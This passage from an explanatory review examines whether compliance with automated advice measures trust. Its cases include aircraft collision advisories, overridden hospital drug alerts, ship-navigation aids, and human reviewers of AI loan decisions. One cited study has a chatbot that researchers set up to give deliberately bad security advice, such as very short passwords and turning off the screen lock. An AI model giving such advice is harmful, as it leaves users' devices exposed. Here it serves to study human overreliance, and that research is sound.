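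Seeing the other aircraft probably does not explain all the poor responses. Pilots should see it most often at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, and 46 per cent of the advisories that pilots reported not following occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13 per cent of those they followed. But Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance with climb and descend advisories at high altitude too. The survey may also miss pilots who responded too weakly without realising it or were reluctant to admit breaking a rule. Of the 194 pilots who reported a case, 28 per cent did not say how many they had experienced.

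### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record. If a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it, an alert appears. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu. The doctor has usually decided before the advice appears, as in an answer-first experiment.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Experts, including doctors and pharmacists, checked the recorded reasons for overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent.

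Experts within a study usually agreed closely, but results varied widely between studies. For alerts about drug interactions, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from zero to 95 per cent. Differences in the alerts and the patients may explain some of this variation, but the experts' standards probably matter too.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, found that clinicians overrode 60 per cent of drug interaction alerts. Experts reviewed a sample of 496 overrides and judged 68 per cent of them appropriate. Many of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the result may not apply to their colleagues.

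### False alarms

Clinicians can be right to override most alerts if most are false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. An alert system detects 16 of them, but it also goes off for 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14 per cent, are true.

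Careful and careless doctors can have the same override rate. A doctor who examines every patient and treats only the 16 with sepsis overrides 98 of the 114 alerts, or 86 per cent. Dismissing 98 alerts at random would produce the same rate but miss about 14 of the 16 cases.

Halving the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would leave 49 false alarms among 65 alerts, so the careful doctor would still override 75 per cent. Designers could reduce false alarms further by making the alert less sensitive, but it would then miss more patients with sepsis.

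False alarms can reduce compliance in two ways. People may learn that alerts are usually wrong and reasonably give them less weight. They may also develop alert fatigue, seeing so many alerts that they stop paying attention even to important ones. Poly and colleagues attribute alert fatigue partly to false alarms and to messages that do not explain why the alert appeared.

A study by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues included in their review, suggests that clinicians do not always tell useful alerts from useless ones. The last column of the table shows the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that experts judged inappropriate.

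| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, although experts judged most of the allergy overrides appropriate and few of the kidney overrides. This could be a sign of alert fatigue, but clinicians may also have had good reasons that the experts' criteria did not cover. The study's override rate for interaction alerts was about the same as in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, but its experts judged only 12 per cent of these overrides appropriate, compared with 68 per cent in that paper.

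### The reasons doctors record

The most common reasons for overriding an alert in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons. A patient who has taken two drugs together safely for years may be at less risk than the alert indicates.

But a doctor who has to choose a reason before the order can go through has an incentive to choose whichever is quickest or easiest to defend. Someone who did not read the alert can still select "will monitor". The menu also limits the answers doctors can give. Lack of time is not among the most common reasons in the review, but doctors may still have been short of time, since few would want to record that they were too busy to read a safety warning.

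In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For 37.7 per cent, the records contained no reason.

Unreliable reasons also make judgements about whether an override was appropriate less certain, because experts often accept a promise to monitor the patient as a good reason. Researchers can partly check these promises against patients' charts. If a doctor recorded "will monitor" for a drug that can harm the kidneys, they can see whether anyone ordered a kidney test in the following days. A test would show that monitoring took place, but not that the doctor was planning it when overriding the alert.

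Pilots did not have to give a reason before they could continue flying, but their reasons may be unreliable because the survey asked them to recall events from up to five years earlier. A pilot who froze for a few seconds might later remember deciding to avoid the other aircraft by eye.

### Workload and time pressure in hospitals

The Saudi study counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. At that rate, a doctor who orders 20 drugs sees about 65 alerts. Spending ten seconds on each would take almost 11 minutes, so dismissing them quickly saves a lot of time.

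There is less evidence about doctors who are especially short of time. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* notes that less than a tenth of related research has examined emergency departments. One study in the review by Poly and colleagues found that doctors overrode 94 per cent of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 per cent on general wards. Time pressure may explain some of this difference, but emergency patients also have different conditions and need different drugs.

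If time pressure does lead doctors to override alerts, it has the opposite effect in many experiments where people see the advice before deciding. In those experiments, time pressure increased compliance, and accepting the advice was usually the quickest way to finish. A doctor who has already chosen a drug can finish sooner by overriding the alert than by looking for an alternative. People under time pressure may therefore tend to choose whichever response is quicker.

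### A rare order and a constant stream of advice

Pilots receive a resolution advisory about once every 5,500 to 6,500 flight hours, according to the estimates EUROCONTROL cites. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one every seven or eight years. Alerts are much more common in hospitals, and doctors can usually decide whether to follow them.

Obeying an unnecessary warning also does less harm in a cockpit. The pilot usually just changes height briefly, whereas a doctor who obeyed every alert would deny some patients drugs they need. A rule that makes sense for TCAS could therefore harm patients in a hospital. Pilots and doctors differ in so many ways that comparing their compliance rates cannot show how much of the difference comes from the rule, the rarity of the signal or the consequences of obeying it.

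Training may help pilots respond to a signal they seldom hear. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, although their communication and overall performance got worse. Pilots can rehearse a climb in the same way, but *TCAS RA Survey* reports that only about 30 per cent of training covers some of the rarer and more demanding advisories, such as those to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude.

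Automation can also make compliance easier. Airbus offers one function that helps crews fly an advisory correctly and another that reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automating the response made full compliance more common but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

Hospitals can use a "hard stop", an alert that blocks the order, to make compliance closer to compulsory. Poly and colleagues cite evidence that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides, but they recommend using them judiciously. A hard stop on an allergy alert could prevent a dangerous mistake, but it could delay an urgently needed drug if the allergy record is wrong.

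## What a compliance rate says about trust

If a hospital blocks an order until the doctor follows an alert, the doctor will comply whatever they think of the alert. Studies that measured trust and compliance in the same people have found only a weak relationship between them, though researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust when people are free to refuse.

### How closely trust and compliance go together

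Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 students to keep a simulated ship from colliding with another. On each trial, an automated aid recommended a course, and the students had eight seconds to choose their own. The aid was right on 28 of the 32 trials that required a turn. At the end, the students rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted it to give accurate advice. These ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with how often the students had complied.

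The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Here that share is 0.45², or about 20 per cent, so about 80 per cent of the variation in compliance was unrelated to rated trust. A second experiment had 56 students and a less reliable aid. Trust and compliance shared 35 per cent of their variation among students who saw how confident the aid was (a correlation of 0.59) and 45 per cent among those who did not (a correlation of 0.67).

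Some of the remaining variation is measurement error. One question at the end of 40 trials measures trust only roughly, which makes its correlation with compliance look weaker than it is. Suppose the trust question had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, and the compliance rate had a reliability of 0.8. If the observed correlation were 0.45, the true correlation would be 0.45 / √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.65. Trust and compliance would still share less than half of their variation.

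The students' compliance also depended on what the aid recommended. They had learned a rule of navigation that usually favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. In the first experiment, they followed 82 per cent of the aid's correct recommendations to turn right and 61 per cent of its correct recommendations to turn left. A student's trust in the aid as a whole cannot explain this gap, because the same aid gave both kinds of advice in the same session. Many students would probably have turned right without the advice.

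Other studies have found weaker links. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) averaged 25 correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they used or followed it. The average was about 0.15, which means the two measures shared about 2 per cent of their variation. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study of six people, and correlations in such small samples vary widely by chance. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found a low average correlation.

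These correlations compare different people. A sceptical novice may comply more often than a trusting expert because the novice has less knowledge to rely on, even if each would comply more as their own trust grew. Experiments that change the advisor are more informative. Patton and Wickens found that more reliable automation increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

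Trust can also rise with little or no change in compliance. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people tried to work out which of six ships on a screen was hostile, while an aid highlighted the most likely one. Half of them also read why the aid had highlighted that ship. That half rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 in the other group, a significant difference. But they followed the aid on 88 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

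Time pressure might change compliance without affecting trust. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that a high workload can have this effect, but there is little evidence either way. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour. In one, people with a heavier workload trusted the automation more and complied more with its alerts. In another, workload changed neither trust nor reliance. In the third, people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, yet they also spent less time checking it.

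### Following advice without trusting it

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, observed people following advice they said they distrusted. Fifteen participants set up security on a work laptop with help from a chatbot. It gave good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four letters or turning off the automatic screen lock. The participants thought they were testing how useful the chatbot was.

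One participant did not know how to configure a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another doubted the chatbot's advice about passwords but still made a password from the names of a friend and a pet. Conversely, one person rated the chatbot as trustworthy on encryption but ignored its advice to leave the laptop unencrypted.

The study is too small to show how common such cases are, and its counts of how often people followed the bad advice are inconsistent. The participants had no internet access and were instructed in each task to ask the chatbot, so some who distrusted it may have seen no other way to finish.

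If trust largely determined compliance, people who are generally trusting should comply more. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) tested this with data from three earlier experiments. In each, a robot advised people about protective gear as they went from building to building. The participants had answered 12 questions about their disposition to trust, such as whether most people keep their promises. Their scores did not predict compliance in two of the datasets. In the third, people who scored one point higher complied about five percentage points less.

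People's early decisions were a better guide to their later compliance. In all three datasets, whether someone followed the robot's first recommendation helped predict how often they followed later ones. In the third dataset, people who followed the first recommendation complied nearly 12 percentage points more often afterwards than those who didn't. Those who followed the recommendation that came just after the robot's first mistake complied nearly 19 points more often.

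The questionnaire was about trust in other people and was designed for online shopping, so we can learn little from these results about trust in a particular robot. Early compliance need not reflect trust either. Someone who wants to finish quickly will tend to comply both at the start and later on for that reason.

### How a deadline changes the rates

As in the earlier passport example, haste can raise the switch rate even if people are no more willing to defer. It can also lower the agreement rate at the same time. Take an answer-first task with two possible answers, such as comparing two faces. The person's initial answer is right with probability *a* and the advisor's with probability *b*. If their errors are independent, they disagree with probability:

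*d* = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

If the person switches in a fraction *s* of these disagreements, then:

switch rate = *d* × *s*

agreement rate = 1 − *d* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose the advisor is right 92.3 per cent of the time, as in the face-matching experiment, and time pressure lowers the person's accuracy from 68 to 62 per cent. With or without time pressure, the person follows the advice in 45 per cent of disagreements.

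| Measure | With time | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that are right | 68% | 62% |
| Initial disagreements with the advisor | 34.8% | 39.8% |
| Switch fraction | 45% | 45% |
| Switch rate | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Agreement rate | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| Right advice followed | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| Wrong advice followed | 62.6% | 65.9% |

This person would seem more compliant under pressure to a researcher who recorded only the switch rate, but less compliant to one who recorded only the agreement rate. They also follow wrong advice more often under pressure, because more of their own mistakes happen to match it.

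The same calculation can be applied roughly to the face-matching experiment, where switching rose from 14.8 to 17.7 per cent as initial accuracy fell from 68 to 63 per cent. If the participants' errors were independent of the system's, the share of disagreements in which participants switched rose only from about 43 to 45 per cent. About three fifths of the rise in switching would then come from extra disagreements and the rest from a greater willingness to switch. These figures could be some way off, because the participants and the system may have found the same pairs difficult.

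The switch fraction is the best of these rates for judging willingness to defer, but it still depends on people's confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the advisor. Suppose a person believes an advisor is right 80 per cent of the time. If the person feels 90 per cent sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the chance that the advisor is right is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31 per cent, and the person should keep the answer. If haste leaves the person only 70 per cent sure, the chance rises to 63 per cent and the person should switch, even though their opinion of the advisor is the same.

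### Separating trust from other causes

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice lets researchers exclude decisions that people would have made anyway, but it doesn't reveal why people switched. It can also make people less willing to switch.

Trials with wrong advice show whether people notice an advisor's errors. In the experiment with hostile ships, Patton and colleagues found that people followed the aid on 87 per cent of all trials and on 71 per cent of the trials where it was wrong. The aid was right about 87 per cent of the time, so people must have followed about 89 per cent of its right advice. They caught some of its errors but missed most.

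How much we can infer from a compliance rate depends on the number of possible answers. Without the aid, people correctly identified the hostile ship and its behaviour about half the time. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the other five ships, they would have picked the ship that the aid wrongly highlighted only about 10 per cent of the time. A compliance rate of 71 per cent therefore suggests that the aid had a strong influence. In the two-answer example, the hurried person would have given the wrongly advised answer 38 per cent of the time without any advice, so 71 per cent would be weaker evidence of influence. The 10 per cent estimate is probably too low, though, because a ship that the aid wrongly highlighted may also have looked hostile to people.

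Pharmer and colleagues found a smaller gap in their first experiment, where students followed 72 per cent of the right advice about turns and 68 per cent of the wrong advice. In the second, the figures were 75 and 57 per cent. Such gaps measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows wrong advice may have trusted the advisor, run out of time, or been unable to spot the error.

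Varying the payoffs can separate a person's opinion of the advisor from a wish to save time. Take the earlier example of a person who needs 30 seconds to work out a problem, is right 85 per cent of the time and earns 100 points for a right answer. An experimenter could gradually raise the cost of a second until the person stops working and accepts the advice. If *c* is the cost at that moment, the person is acting as if the advisor's accuracy were:

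implied accuracy = 0.85 − 30*c* / 100

Someone who stops working out answers and accepts the advisor's when the time penalty reaches 0.2 points a second is treating the advisor as 79 per cent accurate. Switching only at 0.5 points a second implies an accuracy of 70 per cent. At 0.6 points a second, both people would accept every answer, so their compliance rates would be identical.

This method assumes that people know their own accuracy and care only about points. Someone who enjoys solving problems, or who deviates to test the advisor, would appear to have a lower opinion of it than they do.

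Experimenters can similarly shorten only the time for reconsidering. The number of initial disagreements then stays the same, so any change in the switch rate must come from the switch fraction. That change could still reflect a lack of time to think rather than a different opinion of the advisor.

Without mentioning trust, researchers can also ask people why they complied, as Weerawardhana and colleagues did, but people may still invent a reason afterwards. It might be more useful to ask people, before they decide, to estimate the probability that the advisor is right about the case at hand. Researchers could then check whether those who comply expect the advice to be right. Under a tight deadline, they would have to stop the clock while people answered.

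### Following too much advice, or the wrong advice

Researchers can't say that people follow an AI too often without knowing how often people should follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify a contradiction in the usual approach. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too rarely. Yet researchers who examine the errors in such experiments often find that the largest losses came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

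The hurried person in the face-matching example fits both descriptions. They follow 66 per cent of the wrong advice, which looks like overreliance. But when they and the advisor disagree, the advisor is right 88 per cent of the time. They switch in 45 per cent of these disagreements, whereas someone who could not tell when the advisor was right should switch every time.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the switch fraction. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each kind of case, how likely the person and the AI are to be right. They then divide the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

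Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 images. The AI is right about 54 of the 60 sharp ones, but only 16 of the 40 blurred ones, so the person is right about the other 24. The person does best by following the AI on sharp images and their own judgment on blurred ones, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 right answers. The table compares this with other ways of using the AI.

| How the person uses the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
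|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it on the 60 sharp images | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it on 60 images at random | 54 | 0 | 24 |
| Follows it on 50 sharp images | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| Follows it on 50 images at random | 50 | 8 | 20 |

A person who follows the AI on 60 randomly chosen images has the ideal switch fraction but gets 24 fewer answers right. If a deadline kept people from noticing which images were blurred, they could go from the best result in the table to one of the worst while following the AI just as often.

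Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a person and an AI together could gain over the better of the two working alone. In this example, the AI alone gets 70 answers right and the best possible combination gets 78, so each loss is divided by eight. The researchers applied the method to three published experiments and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

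Neither kind of loss measures trust. A person may follow an AI too rarely because they distrust it, overrate themselves or have too little time to reconsider. The method also requires initial answers and a good estimate of how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case. Because time pressure makes the initial answers worse, researchers would have to calculate the ideal switch fraction separately for each time limit.

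### Work with many decisions

The measures described so far suit tasks in which a person receives one recommendation and makes one decision. But a programmer who works with an AI may exchange dozens of messages with it, copying some of its suggestions, rewriting others and ignoring the rest. For such work, *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the effort a person hands over to the AI.

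They first use software to divide a recording of the person's screen and keystrokes into steps. A language model then estimates which steps an average person would have needed to do the AI-assisted parts alone. If the recorded work has *n* steps and the estimated work without AI has *m*, then:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

A person who took 12 steps with an AI and would have needed 20 without it has a score of (20 − 12) / 20, or 0.4.

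To test the measure, the researchers asked 40 experienced freelance programmers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The average score was 0.451 for programmers given one hour and 0.308 for those given four, a significant difference. The two groups did not clearly differ on other measures. About 15 per cent of the code came from AI in the one-hour group and 5 per cent in the four-hour group, but this difference narrowly missed significance. Both groups rated their mental effort almost the same.

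In the recordings, the programmers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 26 per cent of interactions, compared with 12 per cent for those with four hours, and they rejected it less often.

This experiment is weak evidence that time pressure increases reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that effect from earlier research and used it to check that their score worked. The score also depends on a language model's estimate of work that nobody did. Since the estimate describes an average person, it may be too high for an expert and too low for a beginner.

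Trust is only one possible cause of a high score. The programmers with one hour may have trusted their tools no more than the others did. Programmers with higher scores tended to understand their finished code slightly less well, but 11 programmers with moderate or high scores understood theirs well. Five of these 11 said they had used the AI for features they did not know how to build, and the researchers think they were using it to learn.

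### When compliance is good evidence of trust

Kohn and colleagues note that an occasional questionnaire rating reduces trust to a single number and can miss how trust changes during a task. They also criticise researchers who write their own questions without checking what the answers measure.

People's ratings of an AI may not reveal how carefully they check its work. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement about a situation, along with its reasoning. In many cases they had altered the reasoning to include an error. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated how much they agreed with the judgement and whether they would trust the AI to make similar judgements.

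Agreement and trust correlated at 0.82, far higher than the usual correlation between trust and compliance. The correlation was so high partly because participants gave both ratings one after the other, on similar scales, and did not have to act on the judgement. When the AI's wording was confident, participants noticed fewer errors but gave almost the same ratings, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that they had become less critical.

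Where people look may be a better sign of trust than whether they comply. In Patton's review, people who trusted automation more spent less time checking it, with an average correlation of −0.31. But this average combines three correlations from two studies, one with 35 participants and the other with six. People in a hurry may also spend less time checking automation, however much they trust it.

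Compliance can be good evidence of trust if the risks, the payoffs and people's freedom to choose stay the same. Suppose two groups of officers compare the same faces with the same time limit and pay, and their initial answers are equally accurate. The first group has seen the software make few mistakes, and the second has seen it make many. If the first group switches to the software's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements and the second in 40 per cent, the most likely reason is that the first group trusts the software more. A comparison between a quiet morning and a busy evening would be much harder to interpret, because the length of the queue also affects the officers' accuracy and the value of their time.

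Behaviour is also useful to designers who only need to predict what people will do. Gurney and colleagues point out that a robot can easily record whether someone follows its first few recommendations, while a questionnaire is often impractical. The robot could then explain its advice more fully to people who tend to reject it, although the record would not show why they do.

### Human oversight of AI

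An organisation that has a person approve an AI's decisions can easily count the approvals. But the count, like a doctor's override rate, is weak evidence of whether the person is an effective check on the AI.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer studies each case and rejects 40 of the wrong decisions. Another has a few seconds per case and rejects 40 decisions that look odd, only two of which are wrong. Both reviewers approve 96 per cent of the decisions, but the first lets 10 errors through and the second lets 48 through.

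The approval rate does not show how much either reviewer trusts the AI. The first may trust it and still check every case because the job requires it, while the second may distrust it but approve most cases to keep up with the work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias and override the system's output. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

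An organisation could test its reviewers by placing cases with known errors among the ordinary ones. It would need to count both the errors reviewers catch and the right decisions they reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The kind of error matters too. In the study by Park and colleagues, people reported an error in 69 per cent of cases where the AI's reasoning contradicted itself, but in only 39 per cent where it left out an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of cases where the reasoning was sound. A test that used only contradictions would make reviewers look better than they are.

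The organisation would also need enough test cases. If a reviewer catches eight errors out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to 71–87 per cent.

Reviewers should take the test at their normal working speed. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors with five minutes per case may catch far fewer with 20 seconds, even if their approval rate is the same.
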